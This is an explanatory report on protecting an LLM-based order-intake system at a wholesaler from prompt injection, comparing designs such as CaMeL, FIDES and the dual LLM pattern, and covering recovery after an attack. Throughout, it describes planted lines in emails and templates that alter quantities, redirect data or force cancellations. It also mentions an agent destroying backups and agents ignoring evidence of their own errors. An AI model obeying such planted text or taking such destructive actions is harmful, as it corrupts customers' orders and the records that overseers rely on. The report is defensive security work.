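Filters that judge text have the same problem, and it grows with the number of checkpoints. The filter in Paul and Nandy's tests wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If each of the wholesaler's 600 daily orders passed through it once, it would hold about 14 genuine orders a day. The researchers also give an example of a job in which agents exchange 15 messages. If every order involved that many and the errors were independent, each order would have about a 29% chance (1 − 0.977¹⁵) of at least one false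 alarm, and more than 170 orders a day would wait for a clerk. The real number would probably be lower, because a single awkward phrase would tend to cause several of the alarms.

OpenAI warns that staff can turn to tools with less oversight when controls make legitimate work difficult. A clerk with 200 orders on hold might paste them into an ordinary chatbot and copy the results into the ERP system. The orders would then bypass the wholesaler's checks, and it would have no record of what the model had read.

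Permission limits usually cause fewer stoppages than filters because they don't depend on judging whether a text is suspicious. A café's order almost never needs to change another customer's account, so refusing such changes blocks little legitimate work. Staff have to set up exceptions in advance, such as for a chain whose head office orders for five branches. Paul and Nandy measured no delay from permission limits, while signatures and filters together added 225 milliseconds to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds.

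The wholesaler can also reserve strict checks for actions where a mistake would be hard to undo. It might let ordinary new orders through with a loose check on quantity, because staff can correct them until dispatch, and require approval for deletions, credit limits and changes of address. If a clerk reviews 12 such changes a day at three minutes each, the work takes 36 minutes. An attacker who floods this queue cannot hold up new orders, but may delay a café's cancellation until after its order has been dispatched.

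## Can a system be built so that planted text cannot trigger harmful actions?

Permission limits confine an agent to certain records, but a document can still influence what the agent does with them. If the café is allowed to cancel its own orders, a hidden line in its order template may lead the agent to cancel one. Some researchers therefore design systems in which planted text cannot add an action, even if it completely misleads the model that reads it. Either the system fixes the sequence of actions before any model reads untrusted text, or ordinary code checks each action against a record of where its data came from.

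Such designs are meant to rule out some harmful actions entirely, not just lower the attack success rate. For example, a program with no step that deletes orders will not delete any, however often an attacker tries. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that catching 99% of attacks is not good enough in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

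All these designs start from a request that the system can trust. In most research, an employee makes that request, for example by asking an assistant to summarise the day's email. At the wholesaler, the request is in the stranger's email. The developers therefore have to write a standing request, such as "Book the order in the next email for the customer who sent it", and treat everything in the email as data.

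### Designs that suit an order desk

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers discuss how the designs would apply to ten applications, including a booking assistant and a tool that screens CVs, but they did not attack working systems.

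In the simplest design, the action selector, the model only picks from a list of actions that developers prepared. The wholesaler's list might contain "book a new order", "send the customer a copy of their last invoice" and "pass to a clerk". The model never sees the result of the action it picks, so another customer's delivery note in the ERP system cannot reach it. But it does read the café's email, and text planted there can make it pick the wrong entry. The design's safety therefore depends on the most harmful entry on the list. If the developers add "cancel all of this customer's orders", a hidden line in the email can make the model pick it.

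An agent can handle longer jobs if it makes a plan before it reads anything untrusted. For the standing request, the plan might be to read the email, check the stock, book the order and send a confirmation. The email cannot add a fifth step, but it can affect what goes into the other four. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a manager the day's schedule. A hostile calendar entry can change what the manager reads, but cannot make the assistant write to anyone else. Steps that look harmless can also do damage when combined. An assistant allowed only to find and move files could still move confidential ones to a public drive. A plan that includes "update order" also puts other orders at risk if the order number comes from the email.

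The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a planning model to choose actions and call tools. Only a second model, the reading model, receives untrusted text, and it has no tools. Software stores the reading model's answer in a variable, which the planning model can refer to by name without receiving the contents. For example, the planning model can put the variable "quantity" in an order, and ordinary code fills in the number. If the café's email contains a command to delete every order, only the reading model receives it, and that model has no tool for deleting orders.

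Developers can also start a separate copy of the reading model for each document. In the CV example, a candidate could then inflate their own score but not lower a rival's. Another design removes the original request before the model writes its reply, so a hidden line in an order could not affect the wording of the confirmation.

The wholesaler's form-filling version already has most of this protection, because ordinary code sets its steps in advance. An agent is harder to protect because it has to handle varied requests.

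### One order through CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", combines an advance plan with an isolated reading model. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. For the wholesaler's standing request, a simplified program might look like this:

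```
email    = get_next_email()
customer = find_customer(email.sender)
order    = ask_reading_model("List items, quantities and date",
                             email.text, OrderForm)
create_order(customer, order)
send_confirmation(customer, order)
```

The planning model writes all five steps from the standing request and the descriptions of the available tools. Its input does not include the email, so the email cannot have influenced the steps.

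An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program step by step, then fetches the email and looks up the customer by the sender's address. In the third step, it passes the email's text to the reading model, which must answer in a fixed format, here called OrderForm. The format allows item numbers, whole-number quantities and a date, but no free text.

The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. If the mail server has verified the sender's address, the developers can treat the address and the customer number looked up from it as trusted. The quantity, 40 tubs, comes from the text of the email, so the interpreter marks it and anything calculated from it as untrusted.

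The interpreter applies a policy before it books the order in the ERP system. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) defines a policy as a specification of which actions and information flows a system permits. The wholesaler's policy for new orders might require a trusted customer number but accept an untrusted quantity below some limit. If the order meets these conditions, the interpreter books it. Otherwise, it rejects the order or refers it to a clerk.

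Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels because separating the two models still lets an attacker change the data a plan uses. In their example, an assistant has to send Bob a document and find his address in meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the plan but can replace Bob's address with their own, and the correct plan then sends them the document. A planted delivery address would work the same way at the wholesaler if the form had a field for it. The label would show that the address came from the email, so a policy could reject it unless it matched one on the customer's record.

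Suppose the café unknowingly uses an order template with a hidden line, and the line completely misleads the reading model:

| Aim of the hidden line | Result with the program above |
|---|---|
| Delete all open orders | Fails, because the program has no deletion step |
| Book the order to a rival's account | Fails, because the customer number comes from the verified sender |
| Order 4 tubs instead of 40 | Succeeds, because the policy has to accept quantities from the email |
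| Return an empty form | Stops the order until a person deals with it |

A stricter policy would not solve the problem of the false quantity. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from data an outsider could have influenced. The same rule for quantities would stop every emailed order, because the café says how much it wants only in the email. The wholesaler has to compare the number with something independent of the file, such as the café's usual order or the owner's reply to a confirmation.

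A planted line can also trigger a deletion if the program already includes a step that deletes something. The program needs separate branches for changes and cancellations, and the reading model's answer determines which one runs. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, untrusted data can affect which existing branch runs but cannot add a new one. A hidden line could therefore turn the café's new order into a cancellation of its last one. The developers can limit the damage by letting the program cancel only the sender's own undispatched orders, or they can leave out the cancellation branch and have a clerk handle those requests.

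### What CaMeL achieves in tests and what it costs

CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo tests but does not fully solve prompt injection. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system also called SecureClaw, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 cases and SecureClaw in 356. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may account for part of its low completion rate, and SecureClaw's developers had an interest in the result.

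When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents, they gave each agent CaMeL's protection but switched off all policies, so the fall in successful attacks came from the fixed programs alone. They also argue that, under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and an untrusted source of data can lose the guarantee, even if every agent has it individually.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but can refer to the values only by name. A café's delivery note would travel as a value, so the order-changing agent could not treat it as a command. Multi-CaMeL completed less of the legitimate work than the unprotected system did, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

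CaMeL also needs more computing. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?* (2025), which proposes a defence that needs less, the median AgentDojo task on GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. If the wholesaler's 20 seconds per order grew in proportion to the output, each order would take 54.6 seconds. Sixty orders would then take 3,276 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour, and one file that hangs the parser for 600 seconds would put the worker behind.

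The wholesaler could avoid most of that overhead because its standing request never changes. The planning model or a programmer can write the program once, and the interpreter can run it for every order.

Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest cutting costs by using a smaller model for reading, because extracting data is easier than planning. This would be risky at an order desk, because planted text reaches the reading model, and the cheaper models did far worse than the expensive ones in the adaptive tests. A misled reading model could supply the wrong quantities for an order, although it could not delete the order.

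Developers also have to write a policy for each tool and keep it current. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but he is nervous about any design that makes users think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he struggles with such policies himself.

CaMeL checks each step of a program against its policies only when the program reaches that step. A program might therefore reserve stock, fail the check on the next step and leave a half-finished order in the ERP system. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of possible states, and software called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the fault and writes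 a new program.

The rules can require actions as well as forbid them. The wholesaler could use this one:

Always (order received ⇒ eventually (order booked or order passed to a clerk))

This rule would catch a program that drops awkward orders but not one that hangs, because a program can contain all the right steps and still wait forever for the reading model. CaMeLoT may also reject safe programs, because it simplifies loops by assuming they could repeat any number of times.

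### Following the data instead of fixing the plan

CaMeL's planning model writes the program in advance, whereas an agent using Microsoft's FIDES system chooses each step as it goes, and code checks every tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. When the system combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label, so a text made from the wholesaler's catalogue and a stranger's email is untrusted. The same rule applies to the model's context. Once the model has read the email, everything it writes is untrusted, and a policy can prevent the model from changing records.

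An integrity label can also list everyone who may have written the data. Combining two texts then combines the lists:

{café A} ∪ {café B} = {café A, café B}

With such labels, the wholesaler's code could enforce the cautious rule that an agent may take an action only if everyone who wrote the text the agent reads is allowed to take it.

Reading a single untrusted email would leave an ordinary agent unable to act, so FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. If the agent needs to know something about the text, it can have a separate model read it and give a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain a planted command, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

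However, one bit can be enough for sabotage. If the question is "Does this customer want to cancel?", the attacker only needs a hidden line that changes the answer from no to yes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical account of such systems, notes that Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their own evaluation. So their results do not show how safe it is.

In AgentDojo tests on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after inspecting them. Across all the systems they tested, the rejected cases included some in which planted text altered the wording of a result without changing the agent's steps or revealing confidential data. Excluding such cases is reasonable in a study of hijacked agents, but for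 an order desk, planted text that changes 40 to 4 in the result is a successful attack.

The checks also stopped much legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
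| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. The lead was 16 points with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was better at working with variables.

The banking tasks are the most similar to order intake. Many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. The checks blocked most of the resulting actions, and Costa and colleagues regard the failure of these tasks as intended. An equivalent system at the wholesaler would read orders but not book them.

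An action can also pass the checks and still be wrong. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. Without reading the payments' untrusted descriptions, it decided that one was suspicious only because the amount was large, and changed the password. The checks allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

Later systems are designed to block fewer jobs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that shows the model the labels and policies so that it can account for them when planning. A person approves only the calls that fail a check, instead of every call with serious consequences. In AgentDojo tests, tracking labels this way reduced approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks. *APPA* (2026) is also designed to let an agent continue after a policy blocks it,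 but it does not reverse changes that a helper agent has already made in other systems.

A policy prevents only the harms its rules cover. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a small test of a policy that blocked outgoing email whenever an agent's context contained both untrusted text and sensitive data. The policy stopped all five attempts to steal data and still let the agent send a harmless email, while a written warning to the model stopped none of the attempts. But this policy covers only email, so it would not stop the same agent from deleting an order.

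### What a complete guarantee would have to cover

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. Just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, a secure agent should turn its user's intention into actions without letting anybody else alter it. The paper calls this goal intent-to-execution integrity and divides it into four properties. The table gives an example of how an attacker could violate each property at the wholesaler, and the paper's rating of CaMeL.

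| Property | Requirement | Violation at the wholesaler | Protection in CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action follows from an authenticated user's instruction | An email makes the agent delete orders | Full |
| Data flow integrity | Data go only where their origin permits | The price list ends up in a confirmation to a competitor | Full |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant text does not change a decision | A hidden line makes the model read 40 as 4 | None |
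| Tool integrity | A tool does only what it claims to do | An address-checking service secretly changes orders | None |

Qu and colleagues based the ratings on each system's design and did not test the systems with attacks. CaMeL's "Full" rating also depends on the developers' policies, since CaMeL can only enforce the data rules it has.

They define judgement integrity with an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

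Here q is the user's request, d is the document, δ is added text that does not change the correct answer, and J is the model's decision. A hidden line that makes the model read the order as 4 tubs violates this rule, because the café still ordered 40. A stranger's order for 400 tubs in the café's name does not violate it, because 400 is the correct reading of the forged document. A note saying that the café counts its tubs in cases of ten is harder to classify, because it changes the correct answer only if it is true, and the model cannot tell that from the note. Even an agent with all four properties could therefore book an order that the café never placed.

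Qu and colleagues consider judgement the hardest property to protect. A model has to read a document to assess it, even if the system keeps untrusted text away from the choice of tools. They argue that the four properties together are sufficient, because an agent can only reason, prepare an action or execute one, and the properties cover every way of corrupting these. Their argument does not cover delay, since a reading model that takes ten times as long to return the correct quantity still satisfies all four properties.

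Neither CaMeL nor FIDES protects a business against its own tools. This gap matters most to businesses that install add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of 42,447 such add-ons for agents.

Qu and colleagues say their standard is a target for comparing defences, and that current systems cannot fully meet it. This is their response to the objection that the standard is too strict for practical systems.

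### How a protected system can still stop

An attacker can still stop a system that runs a fixed program from processing orders. A crafted file can hang the parser, and planted text can make the reading model reason for minutes or return nothing. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the reading model to write an empty summary. The agent then carries out the correct steps but sends someone a blank message.

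When the reading model fails to give a usable answer, an ordinary agent might read its response and try another approach. The planning model cannot safely do this, because an error message from the reading model could contain the planted text. Ordinary code can instead check whether the form has a quantity and, if it is missing, retry or pass the order to a clerk.

Developers must also decide what happens when a policy refuses an action. In Costa and colleagues' basic procedure, a refusal ends the whole job. In their tests, the agent instead received a notice and could try something else. At an order desk, the safest alternative is usually to hand the decision to a clerk, whose time is limited.

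Suppose 540 of the wholesaler's 600 daily emails are plain orders and 60 ask for something the program cannot do. The clerk spends three minutes on each of those 60, or 180 of 600 working minutes. If an attacker's hidden line made the reading model classify another 140 orders as "other", they would fill the rest of the clerk's day. The system would take no false action, but any further orders sent to the clerk would have to wait.

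### Guarantees or flexibility

How much a fixed plan limits an AI system depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions is right whatever the data contain. Booking every plain order is data-independent because the steps are the same whatever the quantities. "Do what this customer asks" is data-dependent because the right steps depend on the customer's email. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

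*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limit of strict separation. If untrusted text specifies the steps, the planning model cannot plan them without reading that text, which strict separation forbids. A better planning model can use variables more effectively, as o1 did in the FIDES tests, but it has the same limit.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the loss of flexibility is worth accepting. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several of their designs.

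The case for flexible agents is that businesses use them for requests nobody foresaw. An agent that can follow only a prepared plan leaves those requests to people. SecureClaw keeps the usual loop, in which the model sees the result of each step before choosing the next, and it completed twice as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that separating planning from untrusted data severely restricts an agent, but add that relaxing the separation brings back the risk that the agent will mistake data for instructions.

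For plain orders, the wholesaler gives up very little by fixing the steps, and it gains a guarantee that no email can delete the order book. But a fixed program would send most complaints and unusual changes to a clerk, so the wholesaler could use a flexible agent for those. The reading model's answer would then determine which emails reach the agent, and a hidden line could make an ordinary order look like a complaint. The developers would therefore have to limit the agent's permissions as if every email it received were hostile.

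## How can a business keep working and restore its records after an attack succeeds?

Even a system with a fixed plan can hang on a crafted file or record a café's order for 40 tubs as 4. The wholesaler therefore needs ways to keep shipping orders during an attack and correct its records afterwards. Suppose two attacks overlap. For ten days, an old email in the document store has led the model to enter wrong quantities in three orders a day, and nobody has noticed. On Monday morning, a stranger starts sending PDFs that hang the parser.

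### Noticing the attacks

An alarm on the quarantine queue would alert staff to the PDFs late, because a file has to use up its retries first, which takes ten minutes at the wholesaler. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues*, a guide for engineers, lists running a queue without a quarantine queue, or without an alarm on the quarantine queue, as a common mistake.

According to *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's engineers pay particular attention to the age of the messages in a queue. If the wholesaler set an alarm for any order that had waited three minutes for its first processing attempt, the alarm would go off about four minutes after the first PDF hung the parser. It would also detect a slowdown attack, in which every order eventually succeeds and the quarantine queue stays empty.

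Wrong quantities don't delay orders, so staff need to look for them separately. According to Google's *Data Integrity*, Gmail's engineers run programs, most of them daily, that check stored data for inconsistencies, and they expect to find a fault within 24 hours. Google advises checking only for errors that would devastate users, because engineers abandon checks that raise too many false alarms. The wholesaler's program might list the ten customers whose orders have fallen furthest below their usual amount.

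To find the cause of an error, staff need the original file and a record of what the model received. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. At one megabyte per order, a year's files (250 working days) take up 150 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

Failed tool calls are an early sign of an attack, so they should trigger a separate alarm. Even three refused requests in a day to change another customer's order would be enough reason for a clerk to investigate.

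The wholesaler can't rely on an agent to report its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures are rough because a language model classified the errors. The study also covered ordinary failures, not attacks.

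### Keeping a few bad files from stopping the rest

Queue software can quarantine a message after a set number of failures, as AWS's *Capturing problematic messages in Amazon SQS* explains. The wholesaler allows five attempts, but retrying helps only with temporary faults. The developers can therefore keep retrying after ERP errors and quarantine a file the first time it hangs the parser. The table shows how much this helps.

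| Rule for a file that hangs the parser | Worker's time per file | Files an hour that use up the spare 2,400 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts of 120 seconds | 600 seconds | 4 |
| One attempt of 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 20 |
| One attempt of 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 80 |

The wholesaler can also limit the model's spending on each document, for instance to $0.05. A limit for the whole day is riskier, because an attacker can use it up. Suppose the daily limit is $50 and the 600 genuine orders need at most $15. An attacker could use up the remaining $35 with 700 messages that cost $0.05 each, and any more would use money needed for genuine orders. To prevent this, the wholesaler can reserve part of the budget for customers whose addresses the mail software has verified.

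Separate queues keep one sender's files from delaying everyone else's. Amazon gives each customer a queue in some systems with only a handful of customers, but finds this unwieldy with tens or hundreds. Its Lambda service instead has a fixed number of queues, assigns each customer to a few of them, and puts each new message in the shortest of those. If the wholesaler had ten queues, each with its own worker, and assigned every customer to two at random, there would be 45 possible pairs, so blocking one pair would completely stop the processing of files from only about one customer in 45.

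Even two workers would help, one for verified customers and one for everybody else, because the stranger's PDFs would then delay only other strangers. AWS's *Amazon SQS fair queues* describes a similar protection within a single queue, which limits the delay one busy customer causes for quieter ones.

Some queue services also process each group's messages in order without making other groups wait. The café's request to halve yesterday's order can then wait behind that order without delaying anyone else. But separate queues don't help if a hundred cafés use the same hostile order template, because the attack arrives in every queue.

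A circuit breaker is an automatic switch that can stop sending work to a component that keeps failing, then try again after a pause. An attacker could trip it by sending ten bad files in a row, so the software should run a test order with a known result before cutting off the component. If the test succeeds, the files are at fault and should be quarantined. If it fails, the component is at fault and new orders should go to a fallback. A post on AWS's architecture blog warns that engineers learn little about an application from queue figures alone. They also need to record the state of the switch, the use of the fallback and any duplicate processing.

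The attacker can still fill the quarantine queue with hostile files. If each file takes three minutes to check, 200 a day would take up all of one clerk's time. Showing verified customers' files first keeps most genuine orders from waiting behind the hostile ones.

After the developers repair the parser, the system can process the quarantined files again. It should do so carefully, because a PDF that hung the old parser may also contain a planted instruction, which the repaired parser would pass to the model.

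### Taking orders without the model

The wholesaler should keep accepting orders while the parser or the model is switched off. Amazon's order systems tend to keep accepting orders when they have a backlog and process the most urgent ones first.

A fallback needs to work without the software that failed, which the backup at NATS could not do. A second LLM would be a weak fallback because it would need the same parser, and the same planted text might mislead it too.

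A web form with fields for the item number and quantity needs neither a model nor a PDF parser. Ordinary code can process a completed form in about a second, so one program can handle 60 orders an hour. It is difficult to get cafés to use the form, especially those that normally ask for "the same blue tubs as in March". Clerks have to type in the orders that don't come through the form, which takes three minutes each.

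| Orders an hour that arrive by web form | Orders an hour left for clerks | Clerks needed to keep up | Orders waiting after ten hours with one clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3 | 400 |
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 200 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

A wholesaler that has kept only one clerk therefore needs at least two-thirds of its orders to arrive by web form to keep up. It is more likely to reach that share if its customers already use the form on normal days.

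Recovery takes time even after the attack ends. Suppose 60 orders arrive each hour and the order desk stops for three hours without a fallback, leaving 180 orders waiting. If the worker can process 180 orders an hour, it clears the backlog in 90 minutes while new orders keep arriving. If the worker were normally busy 80% of the time, 432 orders would be waiting and it would need 12 hours. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library, a queue receives ten times as much work as the system can handle. If engineers take 30 minutes to stop the excess, the system needs 300 minutes to clear the backlog.

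### Backups and delayed deletion

On Monday afternoon, a clerk making a random check finds an order for 4 tubs where the café's PDF has 40. Staff first revoke the worker's write access to the ERP system, hold the next lorries and copy the logs. They then have to decide how to correct the records.

The wholesaler has booked about 6,000 orders in those ten days, and only 30 of them are wrong. Restoring a backup from before the attack would put all 6,000 at risk, because staff would have to re-enter the genuine orders or merge them back in.

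A business may have no backup from shortly before the attack. The hosting company Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an attack began ten days ago, a customer with only daily backups would have none from before it, and one with weekly backups might have to restore a copy almost 17 days old. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved small-scale corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the fault began.

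An agent can also destroy the backups, as happened at PocketOS. The wholesaler should keep its backups under an account that neither the worker nor any agent has credentials for. A second live copy of the database can't replace these backups, because it normally copies every mistaken change within moments. Google advises businesses to test restoration continuously, because a backup may be empty or incomplete. Its engineers had rehearsed this kind of recovery many times before Gmail lost data in 2011, and they restored more than 99% of the data within the time they had estimated.

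Delayed deletion is a cheaper protection. The software hides a deleted record but erases it only after a set period. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its programming interface. That is long enough to notice a missing database but too short to notice one missing order. Google describes delays of 15 to 60 days as common and says that people report or detect most data integrity problems within 60 days.

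Delayed deletion does not help with an order for 4 tubs, because no record is missing. The ERP system therefore needs a separate delay for single orders.

### Finding and correcting the altered orders

The wholesaler can find the 30 false orders if every record has a tag naming the documents used to create it. When the worker books an order, ordinary code attaches identifiers for the café's email and each passage the retrieval system supplied. The worker also records every change, with the old and new values, in an append-only log. It cannot alter or delete entries, so a misled model cannot remove the evidence.

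Staff use the tag on the first false order to trace it to the café's harmless PDF and a harmful email from March. They then search for every other order with the March email in its tag. Suppose there are 300, and the model got 30 of them wrong. A clerk who takes 90 seconds to compare an order with the original file can check all 300 in seven and a half hours. Without tags, the clerk would have to spend 150 hours checking 6,000 orders.

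When the system rewrites text, the new version has to keep the original's tags. If an agent turns the March email into a note about the café, the note needs the email's tag, or later orders based on the note will look unaffected.

Staff also have to remove the planted text from the document store, or it will spoil more orders. This is usually difficult because removing whole documents discards useful text, while removing too little leaves part of the attack in place (*Needle-in-RAG*, 2026). *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents software that finds the planted part of a document by dividing the text into segments, looking for those that contain commands and then looking for false data near them. Because it starts from commands, it may miss a false statement that stands alone. In this case, the wholesaler can remove the whole March email from the store and keep a copy as evidence.

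Researchers have also automated database repair. *Ancora* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that traces every database and file change to the web request that caused it. After an attack, the system restores an old backup and replays every change except the attacker's. It recovered data with 99.9% accuracy in tests of 20 attacks on ten web applications, and replayed about 111 database operations a second. At that rate, replaying the wholesaler's 6,000 orders would take about four and a half minutes if each order required five operations.

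That speed would not solve the wholesaler's problem. Peng and colleagues tested conventional attacks, in which the hostile request itself makes the false changes. The March email changed no orders when it arrived. The false quantities are in genuine orders from cafés, so Ancora would replay them as legitimate work. The wholesaler has to reprocess the affected orders from the original files, without the March email. Ancora also needs intact logs and somebody to identify the hostile request.

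### Repeating work without booking it twice

Processing orders again can create duplicates, and so can an ordinary slowdown. If a worker takes longer than a set time, the queue treats it as crashed and gives the order to another worker. With a 60-second limit, an order that takes 200 seconds could occupy four workers, each of which might book it. To prevent this, a worker can stop when its time runs out or regularly signal that it is still busy.

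Engineers also make operations safe to repeat by giving each request an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when software resends the request. The ERP system books the first request with a given key and ignores any repeats. Wang and colleagues warn that this can fail with agents, because the model rewrites the request each time and the new version may not match the old key.

*ACRFence* (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this. An agent pays Bob $500, and a receipt service that Bob controls then crashes the agent with a malformed reply. When somebody restores the agent to an earlier point, the model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts a second payment. At the wholesaler, ordinary code should therefore calculate the key from the original email. It should add a version number when staff correct an order, so that the ERP system does not ignore the correction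 as a repeat.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can remove planted text from its memory. In each of ten trials reported in *ElephantAgent* (2026), a language model found the step at which the text had entered, and software restored the agent to the step before it. But the restoration did not cover the files in the agent's workspace, and *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting an agent's message history does not undo changes it has made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep a memory.

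### Goods that have already left

If lorries deliver each order the next morning, 27 of the 30 altered orders will have left the warehouse by the time the clerk finds the first one, and no backup can bring those goods back. A café that ordered 40 tubs and received 4 needs another 36, unless it has already bought them elsewhere. A café that received 400 has to return 360. In either case, the wholesaler has to pay for a second journey.

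Restoring the old backup would make this worse, because the ERP system would show ten days of delivered goods as still on the shelves, and the warehouse might send some of them again. Staff should instead leave the false orders in the records and add corrections, such as a further delivery or a credit note.

One false order can also affect later transactions. If an order for 400 tubs made stock look low, the ERP system may have bought more from the manufacturer. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018) describes database software that undoes a malicious transaction and every later transaction it affected. Corrections outside the database can fail, for example if the manufacturer refuses to take back the extra tubs.

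A delay before dispatch gives staff and customers time to catch errors while they are still easy to correct. *Cordon* (2026) describes an "outbox" that holds an agent's outgoing actions until software has checked them and, if necessary, a person has approved them. The wholesaler could hold its picking list until evening and email each café a confirmation with the quantity. A café that replied in time would get its 40 tubs, but the wholesaler could no longer offer same-day delivery.

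### Legal duties

The wholesaler's records include personal data, such as café owners' names and telephone numbers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on such data, unlawful alteration, loss or destruction is a breach, as is unauthorised disclosure. A company generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put individuals at risk, as Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* explains. The company must keep its own record of the breach even if it doesn't have to report it.

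The wholesaler would probably not have to report a change from 40 tubs to 4, because it poses little risk to a person. It might have to file a report if an attacker changed a contact address and a stranger began to receive a café owner's home address.

These rules may become less strict. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed a proposal to require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. The proposal is not yet law. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

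A company may have to report a stopped order desk under other laws even if the attack affects no personal data. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* names the NIS2 Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) among the laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents. DORA covers the financial sector, so it would not apply to the wholesaler. NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, which include the manufacture and distribution of chemicals. Detergents are chemical mixtures, so a wholesaler with 50 or more employees should ask a lawyer whether NIS2 applies. A smaller one would normally not be covered.

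The wholesaler may also have to compensate customers whose orders it got wrong. The law firm Heuking warns in *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026) that companies using agents without adequate safeguards risk claims for negligence or breach of contract.
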